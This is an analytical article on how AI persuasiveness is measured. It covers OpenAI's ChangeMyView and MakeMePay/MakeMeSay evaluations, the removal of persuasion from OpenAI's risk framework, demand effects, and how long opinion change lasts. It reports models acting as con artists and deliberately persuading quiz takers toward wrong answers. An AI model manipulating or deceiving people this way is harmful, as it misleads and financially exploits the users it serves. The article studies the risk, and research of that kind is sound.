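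"Percentile" is a confusing name for this score, as the last column shows. At a score of 90 percent, the model's typical reply beats 96 percent of human replies, but the model still doesn't meet OpenAI's threshold for superhuman performance. The score is an average over all the model's replies, and the weaker ones lower it.

Disagreement among evaluators also lowers the score. Suppose half of the variation in ratings comes from the evaluators' tastes and moods and half from the replies themselves. A model that scores 80 percent with one rating per reply would score about 88 percent with the same replies if OpenAI averaged many evaluators' ratings of each one.

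### Tied ratings

Two replies will often get the same rating on a five-point scale. Suppose evaluators give these ratings:

| Rating | Human replies | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |

If we compare every AI reply with every human reply, the model wins 70 percent of the comparisons, ties 18 percent and loses 12 percent. Its score is 70 percent if only wins count, 79 percent if a tie counts as half a win, and 86 percent if ties are left out.

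OpenAI doesn't explain how it treated ties. It defines the score as the chance that a model's reply gets a higher rating than a human's, which, taken literally, would count only wins. Even a model that got a 5 for every reply would then score 90 percent here, because a tenth of the human replies also got a 5. Counting ties as half would raise its score to 95 percent. Under either rule, no model could pass the 95th percentile, however persuasive it was. Averaging several ratings per reply would make ties rarer and reduce this problem.

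### Which humans the model has to beat

A model's score also depends on whose replies it is compared with. Suppose a model's replies are 1.2 standard deviations better than those of ordinary forum users and outrank them 80 percent of the time. If delta-winning replies are half a standard deviation better than ordinary ones, the model's replies would outrank them 69 percent of the time. If professional writers' replies are one and a half standard deviations better than ordinary ones, the model's would outrank them 41 percent of the time.

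OpenAI's comparison set was "existing persuasive human responses", which suggests the replies were above average, perhaps ones that had won deltas. A score of 80 percent against those would be more impressive than the same score against all replies on the forum.

But replies that won deltas may be less persuasive than they seem. A reply can win a delta because the poster was unusually receptive, or because it addressed a worry that mattered only to that poster. New evaluators would probably be less impressed, which is another case of regression to the mean. Reddit users also write for free, often in a hurry, so the elite debaters in the British experiment were probably harder to beat.

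### Other tests and other winners

In another test for the o1 system card, people read two short political messages as if they had come across them on social media and chose the more persuasive one. Two different models wrote the messages from the same prompt, arguing for the same side. The prompts asked for various styles, including sarcasm, logical reasoning and posts likely to go viral.

OpenAI found that o1 won 47.1 percent of the time against the latest GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was slightly ahead, although both models were in the same range on ChangeMyView. OpenAI tested a version of o1 from before safety measures were added, because the released version refused to write the messages.

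The results of the two tests are compatible. A win rate of 47.1 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small to show in the ChangeMyView result as reported, because the range from 80 to 90 percent covers a gap of 0.6. Even in the side-by-side test, distinguishing 47.1 percent from an even split would take about 1,100 independent comparisons. The two models may also have different strengths, since a sarcastic post and a careful rebuttal require different skills.

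MakeMePay simulates a scam without human participants. One model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the target, who has just received $100. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each con artist model and reported how often the target paid and what share of the available money it handed over.

OpenAI (2025) used the same test in the GPT-4.5 system card, released that February. GPT-4.5 got payments most often, but deep research, an OpenAI research agent, got the most money. The average payments below are calculated from the reported percentages.

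| Con artist | Conversations with a payment | Share of money obtained | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 before safety measures | 24% | 5% | about $21 |
| o1 as released | 27% | 4% | about $15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | less than 21% | less than $37 |
| Deep research | less than 57% | 21% | more than $37 |

The released o1 got paid more often than the earlier version but took less money. We would conclude that the safety measures had made o1 slightly more manipulative if we counted payments, but less manipulative if we counted dollars. However, the gap of three percentage points in how often the two versions got paid is within sampling error.

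The difference between GPT-4.5 and deep research is easier to explain, because OpenAI read the conversations and found that GPT-4.5 tended to ask for as little as $2 or $3, which the target often gave. Counting payments is like counting flips, because a payment of $2 counts as much as one of $90. The share of money obtained is more like a mean shift. A bank estimating losses from fraud would want to know the share of money obtained, but the number of payments might be a better warning if small payments make people more willing to send larger ones later.

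In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o working out what the word is. GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of these games. Deep research, which had been the best at extracting money, won only 24 percent, fewer than GPT-4o itself.

MakeMePay and MakeMeSay were the only persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 system card, and neither involved people. OpenAI again rated the model's risk as medium. It also said it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence depends on how a campaign personalises and distributes its content and on how often people see it. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The ChangeMyView test didn't cover these factors either, since evaluators rated single replies.

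### Do persuasive-sounding arguments change minds?

OpenAI could have asked people about their own opinions, as it did when it tested GPT-4o earlier in 2024. Ratings of persuasiveness are a reasonable substitute for those answers only if arguments that sound more persuasive also change more minds.

Even a fairly strong relationship between how persuasive a reply sounds and how far it moves people would leave a lot of room for error. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the relationship is the same for human and AI replies. A model whose replies are rated above human replies 90 percent of the time would then move people further only about 74 percent of the time.

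*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured both outcomes. In the study, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through. After each conversation, participants rated its persuasiveness and gave their opinion on the topic again, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

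The sensing raised the average persuasiveness rating from 2.33 to 3.75 before participants knew about it. Across all four conversations, it increased movement toward the model's position by 0.57 points. People moved at least one point toward the model's position in 53 percent of conversations with sensing and 26 percent of those without. Wei and colleagues report this as 3.2 times the odds, although the share only doubled. Participants therefore correctly rated the more persuasive version of the chatbot higher.

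Persuasiveness ratings were less useful after the researchers revealed the sensing. The effect of sensing on these ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was no longer statistically significant, and ratings fell overall. Attitudes showed no clear change of this kind. The attitude results therefore don't support the conclusion that telling people about the sensing nearly removed its influence, though someone who saw only the ratings might think so.

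With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in the effect on attitudes. The announcement also always came halfway through, so participants may have given lower ratings partly because they were tired of the task. Wei and colleagues are cautious about this comparison for that reason.

Participants chose topics on which they held clear views, so regression to the mean may explain some of their movement toward the model, but it does not explain the difference between conversations with and without sensing.

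One participant said the chatbot's points seemed "quite valid" but didn't change their mind because they already had a very strong opinion. An evaluator in the ChangeMyView test could similarly give an argument a high rating without being persuaded by it.

Wei and colleagues also cite experiments in which chatbots asked people to donate to charity. Changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted and empathised with it, but had no consistent effect on their donations. Other studies they cite found that telling people a text came from AI often changed their opinion of the text more than their behaviour. Ratings may therefore be most misleading when something affects people's feelings about the persuader. If OpenAI's evaluators could tell which replies came from AI, their feelings about AI could have raised or lowered the models' scores.

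### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's persuasion tests originally had a role in decisions about releasing models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Goldman and Kahn report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk.

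In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
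- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, but it didn't say which ones they fail. They probably fail mainly on severity, because a propaganda campaign could swing an election without directly killing anyone or causing quantifiable economic damage. Propaganda is also much older than AI, although AI may make it cheaper and more effective.

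The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws requiring labels that show where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse, including influence operations.

Speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, an AI safety researcher at another organisation defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The tests in the o1 and GPT-4.5 system cards partly support the first point, since different tests ranked different models as most persuasive and none measured whether people had changed their minds.

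But this is a weakness of those particular tests. Randomised experiments can measure changes in people's opinions before a model's release, as the British political experiments did. They take longer than automated tests, which is a drawback for a company that releases models often. In the same update, OpenAI put more emphasis on automated testing so that its evaluations could keep up with its releases.

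Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, also criticised it, arguing that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Measuring the average effect on adult volunteers may not capture this kind of risk.

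Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems start to approach it. The timing gives some reason for this concern, because two months earlier OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.5 got paid most often in MakeMePay and had the highest success rate in MakeMeSay. But OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk, the same as o1, so there is no evidence that the old policy was about to block a release.

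OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a "research category", as it did with nuclear and radiological threats. This new label covers risks that don't yet meet the five criteria but deserve further work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepted some of the other changes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* but objected to dropping persuasion entirely. He also criticised defending only against threats that a company can describe in detail.

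Monitoring for misuse after release is a sensible way to catch organised campaigns, and laboratory experiments can't replace it. But it can't show how much a campaign changed its audience's views, because OpenAI doesn't know what those people thought beforehand. It is also poorly suited to detecting influence on ordinary users who ask a chatbot about politics, since they aren't breaking any rules.

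### OpenAI's approach in 2026

OpenAI later returned to harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian rules. It lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severity than the Preparedness Framework, and counts incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The manipulation category covers election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

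The document defines three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. Google has set an alert threshold for manipulation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for two models it released that month, also gives no rating for persuasion. The company rated both models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for cybersecurity, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. It also tested for emotional reliance, one of the factors it had mentioned when reconsidering its persuasion tests. Simulated users held long conversations with the models, and OpenAI measured what share of the models' replies followed its policies. Like a count of manipulation attempts, this measures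 how a model behaves, not how much it influences its users.

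## Paid quiz answers and the wish to please the researcher

OpenAI's evaluators rated other people's arguments, so they never had to report whether their own opinions had changed. Most persuasion experiments do ask that, and some participants may change their answers because they think the researchers want them to. Paying participants for correct answers makes this less likely, because they expect to lose money if they give an answer they believe is wrong.

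### Two pressures on the second answer

When participants answer the same question before and after an obvious attempt to persuade them, they can guess which answer the researchers want. If a quarter of them raised their second rating by 10 points to be helpful, the average pre/post shift would be 2.5 points too high. The estimated treatment effect would be too high by the same amount, since the control group gets no such hint.

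The wish to appear consistent has the opposite effect and keeps people close to their first answer. The two pressures could cancel out or one could be stronger, so researchers have to measure them.

### Telling people the hypothesis

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) told some participants what the researchers expected to find and checked whether the results changed. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, in a text that either emphasized free speech or didn't, and then said whether they would allow the rally.

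Mummolo and Peterson gave some participants a hint about the hypothesis and told others explicitly what it was. In one survey, they told different groups to expect opposite results. None of this reliably increased the treatment effects. In later surveys, they also offered some people a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about five in another, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The bonus had no detectable effect on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

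Many participants hadn't taken in the hypothesis, which weakens this evidence. Only 33 percent of those who received no information could pick the hypothesis from a list afterwards. In the first two surveys, explicitly telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by 10 to 22 percentage points, so many still got it wrong minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays Gaurav Sood's suspicion that demand effects look weak only because participants aren't paying attention. The bonus results fit this explanation, since the Mechanical Turk workers were also the more attentive group.

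Mummolo and Peterson looked separately at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. In the next experiment, the treatment effect was six points larger among these people than among the rest, although the difference was within sampling error. If the difference was real and came entirely from a wish to please, it would have inflated the average effect from about 18 points to 21. A three-point error would make little difference to the 15.9-point effect of the most persuasive British configurations, but it would be as large as the whole effect on candidate preference in the American presidential election experiment.

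### Pushing answers both ways

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed testing how much the wish to please the researcher could affect answers by deliberately adding pressure in both directions. They told one group a hypothesis and another group its opposite, as the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* describes. If this pressure is at least as strong as any hints already in the experiment, the average answer people would give without hints lies between the two groups' averages.

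De Quidt and colleagues ran experiments with about 19,000 people, using 11 standard economic tasks such as deciding how much money to share with someone else. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which would be about four points on a 100-point attitude scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30. However, choices about money may respond to hints differently from opinions about politics.

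Researchers could use the same method with a chatbot. They would tell half of the participants that they expect most people to change their minds, and the other half that they expect most people to keep their views. Within each half, some participants would have the persuasive conversation and others would have an unrelated chat. If the treatment effect were 12 points in the first half and 8 in the second, the effect without any wish to please would be between 8 and 12 points.

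But a chatbot that argues for a policy for 15 minutes may be a much stronger hint than a sentence in the instructions, so the true effect could lie outside the bounds. However, in their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that, for experiments in general, good design is normally enough to deal with the problem, and that bounding works well when doubts remain.

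### Does the first question change the effect?

The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, tests whether asking people about their starting attitude changes the result. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or control condition and randomly choose who answers the attitude question beforehand. The table gives invented final averages for the four groups.

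| | Persuasive conversation | Unrelated chat | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before and after | 60 | 52 | 8 points |
| Asked only after | 62 | 52 | 10 points |

The first question reduces the effect by two points here. Researchers would need about 19,000 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8. The design also can't detect a wish to please that affects everyone who talks with the persuader, whether or not they answered a question beforehand.

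Clifford and colleagues found little difference between asking once and asking twice in their six experiments. Jordan and colleagues repeated four of those experiments and added two others, using three samples totaling 13,163 people. The effect was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons when people had answered a question beforehand. The average reduction was 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.5 to 28.5 percent. If the same reduction applied to AI conversations, a treatment effect measured at 8 points would have been 10 without the earlier question.

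Researchers often put the two questions far apart, hoping people will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues found that this didn't help, and that the reduction was very slightly larger when more questions came in between. Many people didn't know whether their answers had been consistent, so they couldn't have been trying hard to keep them consistent. Of those whose answer changed, half said their opinion had stayed the same, and another 11 percent said it had moved in the opposite direction.

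The reduction was 54 percent among people who correctly described whether and how their answer had changed, and only 2 percent among everyone else. That suggests attentive people feel more pressure to be consistent. But Jordan and colleagues warn that the treatment itself affects who describes their change correctly, so the treated and control participants within each group may no longer be comparable.

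Most of these treatments were short facts, changes of wording or information about where the parties stood. In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, McDonald and Hanmer (2023) tested plain arguments for and against a policy and found the opposite pattern. In their first experiment, they asked 1,969 people whether Washington, D.C. should become a state. Reading that the city's officials had been involved in corruption scandals lowered support by 2.2 percentage points among people asked for their opinion only afterwards, and by 9.2 points among people asked both before and after.

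In the second experiment, 2,002 people considered whether the US government should negotiate lower drug prices. Nearly everyone was in favour at first. An argument that negotiation could limit access to new drugs lowered support by 23 points among people who answered only once and by 51 points among those who answered both before and after the argument.

McDonald and Hanmer suggest that asking people the same question again encourages them to revise their opinion. Participants may also assume that nobody would ask the same thing twice, and so answer the second question by saying what they thought of the argument. This misunderstanding would inflate the score in the same way as a wish to please.

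The two figures in each comparison aren't quite equivalent. The smaller is a treatment effect, while the larger is a pre/post shift, because nobody answered twice without reading an argument. Some people might have changed their answer without reading one. This is unlikely to explain much of a 28-point gap, though the gap in the first experiment was only borderline significant.

AI persuasion experiments resemble McDonald and Hanmer's more closely, since a chatbot openly argues for one side. The AI experiments also have control groups and usually leave several minutes between the two questions, so it would be wrong to assume that their effects are twice as large as they should be. Some found substantial effects without asking for participants' views beforehand. For example, Aldahoul and colleagues found that telling a model to argue for its side added 10.6 percentage points. Asking the question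 twice can't explain that effect, although a wish to please the researcher still could.

### Long conversations with a chatbot

The survey experiments on demand effects are reassuring partly because participants barely noticed what the researchers wanted. People who type replies to a chatbot for ten minutes will almost certainly notice which side it supports. They may also feel awkward about disagreeing with a polite chatbot that has answered all their objections. Some of that awkwardness would also exist outside a laboratory, so it isn't purely measurement error.

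A conversation could also strengthen the pressure to be consistent. Participants in the 2025 British experiments explained their view in writing before the chat began, which probably made it harder to abandon than if they had only rated it on a slider.

These AI experiments put some limits on how large demand effects can be. The weakest model in the British experiments, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved people by only 1.2 points, although its participants answered the same before-and-after questions as everyone else. If the set-up alone led people to raise their ratings, this model should have had a larger effect. However, it is so small that it may have written too poorly for people to tell which position it was arguing for.

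The American election experiment provides better evidence, because the models argued competently for a named candidate and still moved preferences by only two or three points. The wish to please must have been weak on that topic, or offset by the pressure to be consistent. People may be more willing to humour a researcher about an obscure policy than about their vote.

As with Anthropic's ranking, participants' wish to please the researcher should distort comparisons between competent models less than it distorts each model's score. The newer GPT-4o's 3.1-point lead over the older version is therefore more reliable than its total effect of 11.8 points.

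### An experiment with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions or illusions, and forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. One group of 180 worked alone, a second group of 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and a third group of 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

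For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

This design avoids several problems with repeated ratings. Quiz takers gave one final answer per question, so they had no earlier answer to defend or revise. They couldn't easily tell which answer the researchers wanted, and choosing one they thought was wrong would probably cost them money. But everyone was paid, so the experiment can't show how much difference the payment made.

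A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had a new group of people working alone but no human persuaders. In the table, compliance is the share of answers that matched the one the persuader promoted, and the persuasion rates are calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Persuader | Compliance | Correct answers | Change from working alone | Persuasion rate |
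|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, truthful | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points | 26% |
| Claude, truthful | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points | 41% |
| DeepSeek, truthful | 91.9% | 83.6% | +8.3 points | 34% |
| Human, deceptive | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points | 11% |
| Claude, deceptive | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points | 22% |
| DeepSeek, deceptive | 34.7% | 57.8% | −17.5 points | 23% |

Claude was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders, both when truthful and when deceptive. DeepSeek's compliance figures cover only the questions on general knowledge and illusions, which the first experiment also used. On those questions, the human persuaders achieved 89.8 percent compliance when truthful and 28.2 percent when deceptive. DeepSeek's lead over them was significant only for deception. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between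 the two experiments.

The human persuaders had a reason to try, but their side of a chat averaged 14 words, compared with 70 for Claude. The result is a fair comparison with people typing under these conditions, but they might have done better if they could have spoken.

### More room for lies than for the truth

People who worked alone in the first experiment answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly. A truthful persuader could therefore raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to 70.2 points. Paying people for correct answers doesn't remove this difference and may widen it, since people who try harder will probably get more answers right on their own.

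Claude's compliance figures make it look about twice as persuasive when it told the truth, at 88.6 percent against 45.7 percent. But most people would have chosen the right answer without any help. Measured against people working alone, deception had the larger effect, at 15.1 points compared with 12.2. The persuasion rate reverses the order again by dividing each effect by the available room:

truthful: 12.2 ÷ 29.8 = 41%

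deceptive: 15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 22%

Human persuaders had effects of the same size whether they argued for correct or incorrect answers, but their persuasion rate was more than twice as high when they argued for correct ones.

The persuasion rate counts everyone who would have answered correctly as equally open to deception, although some of them know the answer and others have guessed it. If people either know an answer or choose at random, an average score of 70.2 percent means that they know 40.4 percent of the answers and guess the other 59.6 percent, half of them correctly. If persuaders can influence only guesses, truthful and deceptive persuaders can each shift accuracy by at most 29.8 percentage points. Under these assumptions, Claude changes 41 percent of the wrong guesses when it tells the truth and 51 percent of the right ones when it lies, while the human persuaders change 26 percent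 in each case.

This version assumes that nobody who knows an answer can be talked out of it, which is too strict. It also fits the questions about illusions poorly, since people who fall for an illusion aren't guessing. But it shows that the higher persuasion rate for truthful arguments doesn't prove that it is easier to persuade people of the truth. The people who answer correctly on their own may include many whom no persuader could sway.

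Overall compliance was 67.5 percent with Claude and 59.9 percent with human persuaders, but these figures also need to be compared with people working alone. About half of the attempts were truthful and half deceptive, so people who ignored their partner would still comply about 50 percent of the time. Claude therefore added about 17.5 points and the human persuaders about 10, which makes Claude's effect roughly three quarters larger, even though the gap in compliance was only 7.6 points.

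An inconsistency in the results makes the exact rates uncertain. With only two possible answers, complying with a truthful persuader means answering correctly, so the two rates should be equal. But with Claude as the truthful persuader, compliance was 88.6 percent and accuracy was 82.4 percent. Forecasting questions don't fully explain the difference, because there is a similar gap for human persuaders on the other questions (89.8 against 85.4 percent). If the compliance figure is right and the accuracy of people working alone doesn't change, Claude's truthful persuasion rate would be 62 percent instead of 41, still well above the rate for deception.

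### Learning not to trust the persuader

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in compliance, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, while compliance with the human persuaders stayed level. The overall score therefore depends on the length of the quiz. On this trend, Claude's average lead would have been about 12 points in a quiz of three questions and only three or four points in a quiz of 20.

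The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that after people had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance on later questions was 60.5 percent, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference.

People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and those who know more will both catch more lies and need less advice. But that should also be true with human persuaders, so the contrast suggests that people learned to distrust Claude. A wish to earn money would produce this pattern, but a steady wish to please the researchers would not.

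The quiz is less informative about political persuasion. Someone who doesn't know the answer may accept a confident partner's suggestion as the best guess available, without being convinced of it. Researchers also can't pay people for having the correct opinion on immigration or taxes. They can only make it cost money to act on an opinion, as Google DeepMind did with donations.

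## Whether the change lasts: measurements a week to ten months later

Most persuasion scores, including those in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, come from answers that people give immediately after the conversation. This is enough for a quiz answer, which only has to last until the participant submits it, but a change in political opinion has to last until election day to affect a vote, and that may be weeks later.

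OpenAI checked whether changes in opinion lasted in one of its early tests. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) covers two experiments on people's political opinions, one with text and one with voice. The text experiment compared the effects of GPT-4o's articles and chats with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons.

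Those three wins are hard to interpret. Three is a lot if each was a statistically significant lead, but if each was just a higher average, an equally persuasive writer would be expected to get about six. The text results narrowly passed the threshold for "medium" risk, which OpenAI had set in advance. The other three risk categories were rated low, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk overall because of persuasion alone.

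### OpenAI's voice experiment

The voice experiment involved more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. They listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the persuader. OpenAI measured the effect on their hypothetical party preference, then measured it again a week later. The effects below are in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from them.

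| Persuader | Immediately | One week later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 5.74 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Human conversation | 8.85 | 1.78 | 20% |
| AI clip | 6.08 | −0.72 | −12% |
| Human clip | 7.82 | 1.19 | 15% |

The AI conversation had 65 percent of the human conversation's effect at first, but only 46 percent a week later. Over the same week, the gap between them shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0. Whether GPT-4o fell further behind or nearly caught up therefore depends on whether we compare the effects by ratio or by difference. The AI clip had a slightly larger effect than the AI conversation on the day, but a smaller one a week later.

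These changes may be noise. Suppose OpenAI divided 3,800 people evenly among the four persuaders and a control group, and answers had a standard deviation of 30 points and a test-retest correlation of 0.8. Each effect would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, even if everyone came back. None of the four later effects would be clearly different from zero.

The immediate results, which are more informative, showed that GPT-4o's voice was no more persuasive than a human one, and OpenAI rated it a low risk. After the second survey, participants heard clips supporting the opposite side, to undo any lasting influence. This was sensible, but it meant that nobody could measure the original effect later.

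### How to calculate durability

Durability compares two treatment effects, so it needs a control group at both dates:

durability = (persuaded group − control group, later) ÷ (persuaded group − control group, immediately)

Suppose people who talk with a model rate their agreement with a claim at 50 on average beforehand, 62 right afterwards and 58 a month later. The control group averages 50, 52 and 55, because events in the news have made the claim more popular. The treatment effect falls from 10 points to 3, so durability is 30 percent. A researcher who looked only at the people who talked with the model would see their shift fall from 12 points to 8 and conclude that two thirds of the effect had lasted.

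The initial and later effects should also be measured in the same people. Suppose half of an audience moves 16 points and keeps 8 of them, while the other half moves 4 points and keeps none. The average effect falls from 10 points to 4, a durability of 40 percent. If only the first half answers the second survey, the later effect is 8 points, and dividing it by the original average of 10 gives a durability of 80 percent. Dividing it by the 16 points those same people first moved gives 50 percent, which is correct for them but too high for the whole audience.

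Even a carefully measured retention ratio can be very imprecise. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days, with 400 participants. The conversations were meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong, and the effect was 0.187 at both dates. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the change between the two dates runs from a loss of 0.091 to a gain of 0.092, so about half of the effect could have faded without the researchers detecting it.

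### After a month or more

The follow-ups in the table below differ in their topics, models, scales and waiting times. Effects are in points.

| Experiment | Interval | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI voice conversation | 1 week | 5.7 | 0.8 | 14% |
| British politics 2025, conversation on ten issues | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| British politics 2025, conversation on wider set of issues | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
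| British politics 2025, 200-word message | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| US election 2024, candidate preference | 41 days | 2 to 3 | less than 1 | 26% |
| British politics 2026, AI conversation | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| British politics 2026, human conversation | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The conspiracy study, whose effect was still present after two months, isn't in the table because it measured a percentage fall in belief.

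The 2025 British figures are all for GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who answered at both dates, and compared them with the control group each time. The standard errors of the later effects were between 0.4 and 0.8 points, so all three effects were still clearly present after a month.

The message retained half of its effect and the ten-issue conversation just over a third, but the conversation's remaining effect was still slightly larger (3.2 points against 3.0). A persuader that retains a larger share of its effect can have less lasting influence if its initial effect was much smaller. The 2026 AI conversations retained only 14 percent of their effect, but this was more points than the 26 percent retained in the American election experiment.

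In the British results, the GPT-4o conversation initially led the written message by 2.9 points, but a month later the lead had shrunk to about 0.1 points, a statistically significant decline. A campaign trying to change opinions a month before a vote might therefore do about as well with 200 words of text as with a nine-minute chat, and it is much easier to get people to read the text than to have the chat.

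That doesn't establish that the conversation's effect faded proportionally faster than the message's. The conversation's effect fell by significantly more points, but it was also larger to begin with. If the errors at the two dates are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share retained is roughly 24 to 48 percent for the conversation and 23 to 76 percent for the message.

### The surviving third in the American election

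The usual summary of the American election experiment is that about a third of the effect lasted. The referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* give about 34 percent after 41 days. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, treats this persistence as evidence against critics who think such shifts are volatile and don't matter.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, calculated the figure by testing how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up, rather than by comparing the groups at both dates. The slope was 0.34, so a person whose immediate change was ten points larger than another's had, on average, a 3.4-point larger change a month later.

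They chose this method, which they had preregistered, because it is better at detecting small lasting effects. In their simulations, it found a lasting effect 85 percent of the time, whereas comparing the groups at follow-up found one 41 percent of the time.

But a slope like this can appear when nobody has been persuaded. Suppose the conversation has no effect, and each rating is a person's settled view plus a random error. Someone whose settled view is 30 answers 24 by mistake before the conversation, then 30 just after it and 30 a month later. This person seems to have moved six points and stayed there. An error in the second answer instead produces a change that later disappears. If the errors are independent and equally large each time, the slope is 0.5.

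Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating to avoid a statistical artefact. But if slips made up a tenth of the variation in ratings in this example, the adjustment would lower the slope only to about 0.47. The problem is probably smaller in the real data, because the first two ratings were about eight minutes apart and people who remember a careless answer may repeat it. Even so, the slope isn't a reliable estimate of the share of persuasion that lasted.

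Lin and colleagues compared the groups directly and found that 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not significantly different from zero. This comparison gives the better estimate of durability, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a small lasting effect from none.

The answers about how people would vote show how unstable estimates of lasting effects can be. The pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups initially differed by 3.1 percentage points in the share choosing Harris, and still differed by 3.0 points at the follow-up. The equivalent difference in the share choosing Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. Taken literally, 97 percent of the first effect remained and 2 percent of the second. The slopes are in the opposite order, at 0.50 for Harris and 0.63 for Trump. Both follow-up effects have margins of error of about 2.5 points, so the true proportions remaining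 could easily be similar.

Dropout matters here too, because about 16 percent of participants didn't return. As a cautious check, Lin and colleagues assumed that they had all gone back to their original opinion, which lowered the slope for candidate preference from 0.34 to 0.25. The slope fell by about a quarter, more than the share of participants who left, so the people who dropped out had probably changed their ratings more than average.

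### Newer models after ten months

The longest follow-up tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their experiments with AI and human persuaders, about 69 percent of the original participants. Half of the follow-up surveys took place ten months or more after the conversation. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the study.

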